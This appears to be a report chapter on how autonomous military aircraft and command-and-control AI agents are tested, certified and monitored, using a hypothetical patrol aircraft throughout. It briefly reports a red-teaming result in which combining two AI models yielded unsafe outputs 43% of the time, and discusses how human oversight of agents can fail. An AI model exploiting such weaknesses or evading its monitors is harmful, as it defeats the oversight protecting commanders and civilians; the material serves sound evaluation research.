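The evidence on simulator accuracy is mixed, and much of it compares one simulator with another. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a rough and a detailed simulator. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but the matches were mostly scenarios where the car was safe, and rarely ones where it failed. In a scenario where another car cuts in, searches with the rough simulator averaged about 612 tests each and found no failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Searches with the detailed simulator found about 129 failures in 320 tests.

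Comparisons with real flights look better on average. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) tested a drone on nine manoeuvres, each flown 20 times in simulation and 20 times in reality. The average success rate was 62.8% in simulation and 61.7% in real flight. The paper describes the two as statistically equivalent because the difference wasn't significant, but nine manoeuvres are too few to support that conclusion. Its test statistics are compatible with a simulator that does anything from overestimating the success rate by about nine percentage points to underestimating it by about seven.

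In the fuzzing experiment on search-and-rescue drones, the researchers checked individual faults instead of averages. They tried to reproduce six of the simulated failures with a real drone and succeeded with four. In one of the four, the drone switched rapidly between two flight modes and the safety pilot had to save it. The other two failures involved the geofence, the drone's electronic boundary. After crossing it, the simulated drone had ignored a command or responded late, while the real one responded at once. The real drone also often registered a crossing earlier than expected. Such an error would matter a great deal for the patrol aircraft, because much of its test concerns a boundary.

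Equal success rates can also hide different failures. Suppose the patrol aircraft succeeds in ten of 20 missions both in simulation and in reality. In simulation, it fails eight times while searching and twice while reporting. In reality, it fails twice while searching and eight times while reporting. An engineer who trusted the simulation would work on the wrong part of the software. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) measures this for robots by comparing the stages at which trials stop. If s is the share of simulated trials that stop at a stage and r the share of real ones, the disagreement is

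½ × the sum of |s − r| over all stages.

For the patrol it is ½ × (30% + 30%) = 30%, although the success rates match exactly.

Simulators seem better at ranking systems than at predicting their success rates. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* tested eleven language models with two simulated autopilots. On routine missions, the lowest pass rate was 75.9% with one autopilot and 60% with the other, but the models ranked in nearly the same order across the core missions, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Only 27 flights used real aircraft, so this is mainly evidence that the ranking stays similar when the simulator changes. If it also holds in live flight, a team could use simulation to choose between two versions of the patrol software, but would still need real flights to measure how often the better one succeeds.

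### Correcting a simulator with paired missions

A team can use a few real missions to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some trials twice, once in reality and once in a simulated copy of the same situation. Their estimate of the real success rate is

average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

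Suppose the patrol aircraft succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated missions. The team also flies 30 real missions and recreates each one in the simulator. The simulated aircraft succeeds in 28 of the 30 and the real one in 25, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by ten percentage points. Subtracting that from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 82%.

Whether the simulator makes this estimate more precise than the 30 real flights alone depends on whether it gets the individual missions right:

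| Evidence | Missions where simulation and reality differ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Real flights only | | 6.8 points |
| Simulator that is wrong only about three real failures | 3 of 30 | 5.5 points |
| Simulator that misses all five real failures and invents two others | 7 of 30 | 8.6 points |

Both simulators have the same average error, but one helps and the other makes the estimate worse. Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials in experiments with robot arms, but they also describe a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. Like the sample-size formula, the method assumes that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of use. It would also be hard to apply when an opponent reacts, because the real and simulated missions would soon stop matching.

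Testers can also count each simulated mission as a fraction of a real one. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) describes work on combining results from simulation with those from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests using Bayesian methods, which update an estimate as new evidence arrives. Suppose the patrol aircraft succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated missions and 12 of 15 real ones. If a simulated mission counts as a tenth of a real one, the combined success rate is 21.5 out of 25, or 86%. If it counts in full, the rate is 93%, and if it doesn't count at all, 80%. The team should set the fraction before seeing the results, based on how well the simulator has predicted earlier flights, because otherwise it could pick a fraction that gives the success rate it wants.

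Combat is harder to simulate than a farm or a street. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, argue that civilian simulation methods still need validation under adversarial and contested conditions before armed forces can rely on them. Testing of the X-62A built up carefully from software in simulation, to aircraft hardware connected to a simulator, to live flights. But *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that this testing included no real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The intercepts with live infrared data in April 2026 have begun to address the lack of real-world sensors.

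### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated elements in a single mission. Live elements are real people operating real equipment, virtual elements are real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive elements are simulated people operating simulated equipment.

The patrol team could fly the real aircraft over an empty stretch of sea. Two navy crews in simulators would play smugglers who react to it, and a computer would add 40 fishing boats and a few airliners. The aircraft could then meet dense traffic without any risk of collision, and the team wouldn't have to hire 40 boats. The guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

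*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes a Brazilian Air Force environment for constructive simulation that models aircraft, radars, datalinks and missiles. Each simulated aircraft follows a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of checks and actions that encodes standard combat behaviour. Users can design experiments and analyse large batches of runs with a separate software library. An air force could use such a system to run the large batches in the guidebook's cycle or to supply simulated opponents for a live aircraft.

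A flight that mixes a real aircraft with simulated boats tests how the aircraft responds to boats but not whether it can see them, because the simulated boats reach the software as artificial sensor readings, as with TACE's Stimulator. If they appear more clearly than real boats would in waves, the aircraft will respond better than it would to real ones. The team needs some flights with real boats, and it should compare how the software tracks both kinds. Delays also matter, because a virtual crew that sees the aircraft half a second late is a slightly easier opponent.

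### Performance growth curves

The methods so far assume that the aircraft's software doesn't change, but it keeps improving during development. A growth curve tracks this improvement by plotting failures against test time. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests plotting major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, and using the trend to predict when the system will be good enough.

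A common model assumes that the total number of failures after t hours is

N(t) = λtᵝ.

If β is less than 1, failures are becoming rarer. Suppose the patrol aircraft had 20 failures in its first 100 hours and 40 in its first 400. These counts fit a curve with λ = 2 and β = 0.5, which gives a failure rate of 1/√t per hour at time t. The aircraft was failing about once every 10 hours at the 100-hour mark and now fails about once every 20. If the trend continues, the team will need to keep testing and fixing until 1,600 hours to reach one failure every 40 hours.

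That prediction holds only if future testing resembles past testing. The guidebook warns that most such models don't account for changes in the environment. If the team moves from calm seas to rough ones at 400 hours, failures will jump even though the software is no worse. Spending the next 200 hours on easy patrols would improve the curve without any improvement in the software. A boundary search also distorts the curve, since testers who get better at finding failures will record more of them.

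The curve also assumes that each repair, such as replacing a weak bracket, leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Retraining a learned component can violate this assumption by changing the component's behaviour everywhere. In the *ContinualDrive* experiment, all 12 updates to one driving planner made it worse in closed loop. The team can guard against this by flying every major version through a fresh random sample of the same kinds of mission and drawing the curve from those flights alone.

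### When an opponent chooses the conditions

All these estimates assume that testers can predict how often each condition will occur, but in war an enemy can change those frequencies. The 3.1% failure rate calculated earlier assumed that late closures in rough seas make up 4% of patrols. A smuggler can't control the closures, but if he learns of them he can wait for one on a rough day. Against him, the failure rate is close to 30%. Once the air force fixes that weakness, he will look for another, so there may be no stable distribution of missions to sample from.

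This objection is strong against any single success rate for combat but weaker against rates for stated conditions. Smugglers can choose when and where to cross, but they can't make their boats faster or the fog thicker. The team can therefore list the opponent's possible choices, estimate the failure rate for each, and report the worst rate as well as the average. Showing a 90% success rate at 90% confidence for each of 20 enemy tactics takes 22 missions per tactic, or 440 in all, and most of them would have to be simulated.

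The list will also be incomplete, so the team needs people who try to beat the aircraft. The monitor that Singletary and colleagues tested on the X-62A completed all 14 of its flight test points, which included deliberate attempts by a pilot to break its limits. If those had been random, independent missions, the formula would support a success rate of about 85% at 90% confidence, but they were not a random sample. The monitor withstood these attacks, but another pilot might have found a more effective one.

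Porter and colleagues suggest instead comparing how quickly opponents find new ways to exploit a system with how quickly its owners can counter them. Suppose a team playing the enemy needs 30 days to find a weakness in each new version of the patrol software, and the developers need 10 days to fix it and update the fleet. The aircraft is then exposed for 10 of every 40 days, or 25% of the time. If the enemy needs 10 days and the developers need 30, the aircraft is exposed 75% of the time, however well the original version scored.

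These figures hold only if the enemy team has realistic skill and knowledge and the developers notice each exploit as soon as the enemy starts using it. The real enemy may do better than the team. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. Neither flights nor simulated missions will be enough to evaluate those systems.

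For the patrol aircraft, the team can still report its 90% figure together with what the test crews knew, so a commander can stop relying on the figure once the smugglers know more than those crews did.

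## From test results to permission to use the system

Suppose the team has finished testing the patrol aircraft, with 22 live patrols, all successful, and 100,000 simulated ones. The team has also recorded each time the monitor intervened, and listed and explained the surprising manoeuvres. A senior officer must now decide whether a squadron may fly the aircraft without the test team. Watching 22 four-hour patrols wouldn't settle the question, because the squadron will fly different ones.

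### An assurance case for the patrol aircraft

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A small one for the patrol aircraft might look like this:

- Claim: when the radar reaches at least 20 miles and one trained operator supervises no more than three aircraft, the aircraft meets every standard on the evaluation sheet in at least 90% of patrols of this area.
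- Evidence: the team picked 22 live patrols at random from those conditions, and all of them met the standards. In separate tests, engineers aimed the aircraft at the closed square 40 times, and the monitor turned it away every time.
- Argument: the squadron will fly the same software in the same conditions, its operators will have the same training as the operators in the test, and real smugglers will behave like the navy crews who played them. The test results should therefore hold in service.

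The officer can check the software version and the training records in an afternoon. The assumption about smugglers has the least support, because nobody on the team has met one. Another 50 successful patrols against the same crews would raise the success rate that the evidence supports from 90% to almost 97%, but they wouldn't strengthen that assumption. The team could strengthen it by flying against crews who know the aircraft's lap time, or by comparing the crews' tactics with coastguard records. If it can do neither, it should limit the claim to opponents who don't know the lap time.

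The conditions in the claim matter just as much. If the radar's reach is shorter on one in five of the squadron's patrols, and nobody knows how the aircraft performs then, the evidence supports an overall success rate of only 0.8 × 90% = 72%. The team has to test the aircraft in those conditions too or leave them out of the claim.

Richard and colleagues describe what goes wrong when an assurance case lacks a claim, evidence, or a sound argument connecting the two. If the evidence is missing, confidence in the claim has no basis. Testing done without a claim is unfocused. When only the argument is poor, the result looks like assurance although nobody has examined the reasoning. They consider this the main danger with AI agents. It is also the hardest to notice, because the people who write an assurance case usually want the claim to be true. A sensible officer would ask a second team to look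 for ways the claim could be false.

### Approving one task at a time

The officer doesn't have to accept or reject the whole aircraft. Air forces let new pilots fly by day before they fly at night, and let them lead other aircraft later still. Task-based certification treats an autonomous system in much the same way, with an authority approving it one task at a time. For the patrol aircraft, the decisions might be:

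| Task | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and transit | Granted | Few choices, and many successful flights |
| Search with a radar reach of 20 miles or more | Granted | 22 successful patrols |
| Search in rough seas | Withheld | One aircraft can't cover the area every hour |
| Choosing a new route after a closure | Granted under conditions | The operator gives at least 15 minutes' warning, or takes control |
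| Flying close to a boat to identify it | Granted under conditions | The operator approves each approach |
| Return and landing | Granted | Always had enough fuel in the tests |

The squadron can start using the aircraft in calm weather while engineers work on how it handles rough seas. A fault in one task also doesn't have to ground the aircraft for the others.

A condition is useful only if somebody can check it during the flight. The radar's reach changes with the waves, so the aircraft has to measure it and tell the operator when it drops below 20 miles. Otherwise the aircraft may be flying without permission without anybody knowing.

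The comparison with pilots is limited because examiners can rely on a pilot's common sense. With software, somebody has to work out which abilities each task requires and test them. The tools for holding software to human standards were still in development in 2025, so task-based certification is a promising but unproven proposal.

### Tasks that pass separately and fail together

The usual objection to certifying tasks individually is that tasks in a mission compete for the same fuel, time and human attention. Suppose three aircraft have each passed every task, and their operator needs six minutes to approve a close approach. During testing, only one aircraft asked for approval at a time. On a busy night, all three find a boat at once, and the third aircraft waits 18 minutes even though the operator does nothing wrong. By then its boat has moved six miles, and the aircraft has used up fuel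 it needed for the search.

Groups of software agents have the same problem. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for the same operation. Each plan is sound on its own, but they assume different timetables, so they can't all be carried out. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two AI models together, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone. Tests of single models can therefore miss a weakness in the combination. The attacker combined the models on purpose, so the 43% doesn't measure how often agents in a headquarters would cause harm by accident.

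The officer can deal with much of this by treating each combination of tasks as a separate task. The six tasks in the table form 15 pairs, few enough to check each one for shared fuel, time or operators. Testers should then try the worst combinations in full missions before anyone approves them. Richard and colleagues describe a stricter rule for teams of agents, under which adding a member reopens the whole team's approval, however well the new member did in its own tests.

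### When evidence expires

The 22 patrols are evidence about one version of the software, in one area, against one kind of opponent. When any of these changes, some of the evidence loses its value:

| Change | Evidence that mostly survives | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| An update to the route planner | Radar range, endurance, and the monitor if it is separate | All scripted safety cases, then a new random sample of missions |
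| A new patrol area | Response to commands, fuel use, the monitor | Simulated missions on the new map, then live patrols in its weather and traffic |
| A new opponent | Radar range, safety functions | Missions against crews who use the new tactics |
| Learning in use | Whatever doesn't depend on the part that learns | Missions at regular intervals, using the aircraft as it is now |
| More aircraft per operator | Each aircraft's flying and sensing | Missions with the full number of aircraft and ordinary operators |

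Repeating tests can take up much of an aircraft's service life. If the supplier updates the route planner every month and each update requires three weeks of test patrols, the squadron will have an approved aircraft for about one week in four. The squadron could accept fewer updates or use simulation to reduce the number of live patrols.

An air force could also agree in advance which changes need less testing. Richard and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for a limited range of future changes. The air force could accept a similar plan for additions to the aircraft's map, but still require a new set of missions whenever the supplier retrains the planner.

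These rules depend on somebody declaring a change, but an agent with memory can change without anyone declaring it. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that tracks ships for a naval task group and passes its picture from one watch to the next, including its own inferences mixed with the observations. After a month, the officer on watch may be relying on a guess that the agent made in the first week. The software version is the same, so the usual rules don't require a new test. Wiping the memory would return the agent to the state that the testers approved, but the navy wants the agent because it remembers.

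A permission can therefore have an end date as well as a list of changes that cancel it. The patrol aircraft's permission might lapse after six months or at the first change listed in the table. Richard and colleagues also want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty, since otherwise each office can assume another is watching for the change.

### What monitoring in service can add

In service, the aircraft will meet weather and traffic that the test team never arranged. The squadron can record how often it breaks a limit, how often the monitor or the operator steps in, and how long each part of the area goes unseen. But the squadron can't count the smugglers the aircraft misses, because nobody knows how many set out. It could occasionally send out a navy boat, unannounced, to see whether the aircraft finds it.

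Small samples are slow to reveal a decline. Suppose the squadron can score each patrol and investigates any set of 20 with three or more failures. If the aircraft's true failure rate is still 5%, about 7.5% of sets will trigger a false alarm. If the rate has tripled to 15%, only about 60% of sets will trigger an investigation. The squadron would do better to watch measures that change before missions start to fail, such as how often the operator intervenes.

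Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of a system that learns, as it was when the authority approved it. Engineers give the copy some of the inputs from real missions and compare its choices with those of the system in service. When the choices start to differ, the system has changed, and engineers can investigate why. Because this is a form of replay, it can't show which of the two would have done better.

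Monitoring tools that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline because they adjust to it. A fixed baseline avoids this problem.

Monitoring begins only after the aircraft has permission to fly, so the first warning of a problem may be an accident. An air force can reduce the damage by starting with one aircraft in a quiet area and adding more as the service record grows. Richard and colleagues conclude that deciding whether to field an agent becomes a continuing process, because some of the evidence can only come from service.

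### A study of agents in command and control

The fullest recent account of what tests can justify is Richard and colleagues' study of how much confidence current methods can justify in AI agents used in headquarters. It was published two months after the US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026. Agent Network will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

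They screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if its description showed what the tester examines, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. For each method, they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test, which gave them eight assumptions in four groups:

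| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | It builds new sequences of actions as it works |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| | The set of connected systems and tools is fixed | It gains tools and helper agents after approval |
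| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour |
| | The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts behave in the whole as they did alone | Agents feed one another outputs that nobody specified |
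| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to step in | It works too fast, or changes too much, to follow |

To illustrate the first assumption, they describe an agent that proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The agent also proposes to move the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts them by type will put both proposals under "reassign a unit" and may sample only the harmless one.

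Richard and colleagues then drew up ten claims that an assurance case would need for the first three groups, and looked for methods that could support them. In plain words, the claims are:

1. The agent has a limited role, in a stated context.
2. Evaluators can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
3. Software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
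4. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs.
5. They can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified.
6. Authorised corrections reach every part of the system that relied on the wrong information, in time for the mission.
7. Testers have confirmed for the whole assembly what they found about its parts, and can explain any differences.
8. They can observe and test what agents pass to one another.
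9. They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread.
10. They can detect new capabilities or goals that appear only when agents work together.

The first claim relies on a method from the car industry, where developers state the roads, speeds and weather in which a self-driving car should work and then test it in a sample of those conditions. This is harder in war because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the list. For the third claim, a checker can enforce a precise rule, such as requiring approval before an order goes out, but not an instruction as vague as "support the main effort".

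Testers can approach the fourth claim by running the agent many times on the same task with the same starting memory. For the fifth, they can replay a recorded run or alter one item in the agent's memory to see whether the behaviour changes. Logs alone show which memories the agent used, but not which one caused the change. Timing is a problem for the sixth claim, because three agents that have copied a false report may act on it before the correction reaches them all.

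There is less evidence for the last four claims. Testers can plant a known error in a message between two agents and track how far it spreads, but they need to know how much the group's behaviour varies without any error. Richard and colleagues cite a comparison of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. The measures for detecting new group behaviour still lack validated thresholds.

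They conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that testers with mature methods could support narrower ones. For example, "This agent gives commanders good advice" is too broad, but a headquarters might be able to support the claim that, when planning resupply by road with a fixed set of tools, the agent sends no order without approval and its delivery times vary by less than an hour between runs. The narrower claim covers much less of what a commander would like to know, but tests can show it to be false.

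The study is a better guide to where the reasoning is weak than to how often agents fail. Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They inferred the problems from the properties of agents and the descriptions of methods, and they drew their interviewees from their own contacts. Classified programmes may already have solutions, and experienced testers may use methods they have never written down. Many of the proposed methods come from other fields, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

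The biggest gap is human supervision, which governments often promise as the main safeguard. Richard and colleagues identified it as the eighth assumption but didn't assess how to support it. Doing so would require studies of people at work, which their review didn't cover, and a stable picture of the agent's behaviour, so that testers can judge whether people trust it too much. Approval rates are poor evidence that oversight works, because they rise both when an agent improves and when officers stop reading its proposals. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation, and why. Testers could also insert some bad recommendations and count how many of them are approved.

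### What a weapons review needs from testers

If the air force armed the patrol aircraft, lawyers would have to review it as well. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States hasn't, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons, including autonomous ones.

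A reviewer has to judge, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer has to rely on testers for much of the answer, and a single accuracy figure can be very misleading. Suppose a munition recognises 95% of military boats and mistakes 1% of civilian boats for military ones. In a strait with ten military and 1,000 civilian boats, it classifies about 99% of them correctly. But it targets an average of 9.5 military boats and ten civilian ones, so more than half its targets are civilian. In open sea with ten of each, about 1% of its targets are civilian.

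The reviewer therefore needs the two error rates separately, for each kind of boat and each set of conditions, and an estimate of the traffic where commanders plan to use the weapon. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate for civilian boats is below 1%, the team needs 299 independent encounters with them without a mistake. The reviewer also needs to know what the weapon does when it loses its link, how far it can travel before its time limit ends the attack, and how reliably an operator can call it off.

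These facts may support allowing the munition to be used in open sea but not in the strait. Like any other test evidence, they go out of date. If an update changes how the munition recognises boats, the lawyers should review it again, because their conclusion applies to the earlier version. A favourable review also doesn't settle whether a particular attack is lawful, which depends on who is nearby at the time.

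### Staff, ranges and access to data

To produce this evidence, testers need to understand learned software and have a range where an aircraft can choose its own route. They also need the developer's training data, to judge whether it covers conditions like rough seas, and recordings from inside the aircraft's software, to explain a strange turn.

The developer may treat this information as a trade secret, so the government has to ask for it in the contract. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends contracts that require suppliers to share how they designed a system and which parts use AI. Otherwise, testers may not know that a component contains AI. CNAS also wants the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including models of enemy threats, so that programmes don't each build their own. It also proposes changing test safety rules to reflect the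 lower risk to life when nobody is aboard, which could allow more leeway in live tests.

Getting data is a problem even with conventional aircraft. Air Force officials had trouble obtaining timely data on the T-7A, a new training jet, and cybersecurity rules made large files hard to transfer, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The article describes a GAO audit with 13 recommendations, such as giving testers a say in a programme's strategy from the start. The Defense Department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

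Staff are scarce too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines the Pentagon's responsible AI programme, which is meant to make AI safe and trustworthy. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing their responsible use had filled three of its ten posts that month. GAO recommended that the department address the shortage and define who does what in the forum where its components discuss such problems. An earlier GAO audit had recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

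GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said no requirement for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the project's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects can't represent all 378. But if nobody has planned to monitor a system that changes in use, its test evidence may become outdated without anyone noticing.

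### Cuts to the independent testing office

A programme office that has spent years developing an aircraft has good reasons to want it approved. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess weapons independently, after some, such as the M16 rifle, had failed in combat.

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth justified the May 2025 cuts to the office. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He said the office would keep the work that the law requires and the department would save more than $300 million a year.

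The civilian posts that GAO lists total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the department has restored some of the posts it cut. Counts of the original staff vary. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though GAO found that several factors contributed. The end of a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

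The remaining staff told GAO that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, though these staff have an interest in a larger office. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but it concluded that the cuts limit how many programmes the office can examine and how closely.

Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a route for fielding new equipment quickly. Staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests.

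The pressure for speed is growing. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Speed matters in war, since troops may die for lack of a drone that is still in testing. The argument for cutting duplicated work is also reasonable. But in an August 2026 letter, members of Congress wrote that the department had given them no analysis to justify the cuts and had addressed none of GAO's 13 earlier recommendations (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Losing experts is especially harmful for autonomous systems, because the standard methods leave more to their judgement.

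### The end of public test reports

On 30 July 2026, the testing office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The department said this was to strengthen operational security. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

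Concern about publishing test results has some basis. A single report that a radar struggles in rain may be harmless, but software that combines hundreds of such reports could find a pattern. With an autonomous system, an adversary may also be able to exploit a published weakness in every aircraft that runs the same software.

Critics reply that the reports were already unclassified and that the law requires a public version. The letter from Warren and other members of Congress asked the department to restore the reports and answer questions by 26 August. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, found that the old files were still on the department's website on 17 August, though no longer linked, and published links to them. Removing the old reports therefore gives little protection. The department has a better case for leaving sensitive details out of future reports, and it could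 still publish the main findings.

Without the reports, outsiders lose a check on spending. Testers in other programmes and allied countries also lose published accounts of failures, which they learn from while methods for testing autonomy are still new. They will instead hear mostly from manufacturers and from announcements of successful flights.

### British reforms

Britain is also trying to speed up testing. The Ministry of Defence's 2026 reform plan treats testing as a way to understand and improve equipment as well as approve it, which suits systems whose software keeps changing. But the plan is a basis for consultation. *Defence Test and Evaluation* (2024), the ministry page that carries it, says every initiative is "without prejudice or commitment" and still needs approval.

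In February 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence asked for evidence on its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) aims for rules that are as permissive and simple as possible, while recognising the need for safety. Simpler rules could help testers, who now have to deal with overlapping military and civilian regulation. They could also remove a reason to collect evidence, depending on what the ministry drops.

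Some of the new methods are already in trials. Savage's *UK develops test and evaluation capability for autonomous systems* describes Zeus, a project at Radnor Range in Wales that combines live tests of autonomous systems with a synthetic copy of the range. The value of the results depends on how well the copy matches the real range.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that the ministry also needs both enough in-house expertise to be an "intelligent customer" and a trusted market of companies that check AI systems. Such a market could ease the shortage of testers, but a company that depends on developers for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The ministry could reduce that risk by choosing and paying the checkers itself.

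The UK Ministry of Defence is also planning its next long-term contract for test services, which it expects to start in April 2033 and run for ten years, with a possible five-year extension. Britain will probably have to approve its first generation of autonomous aircraft and vessels before it starts, largely with the ranges and staff it has now.
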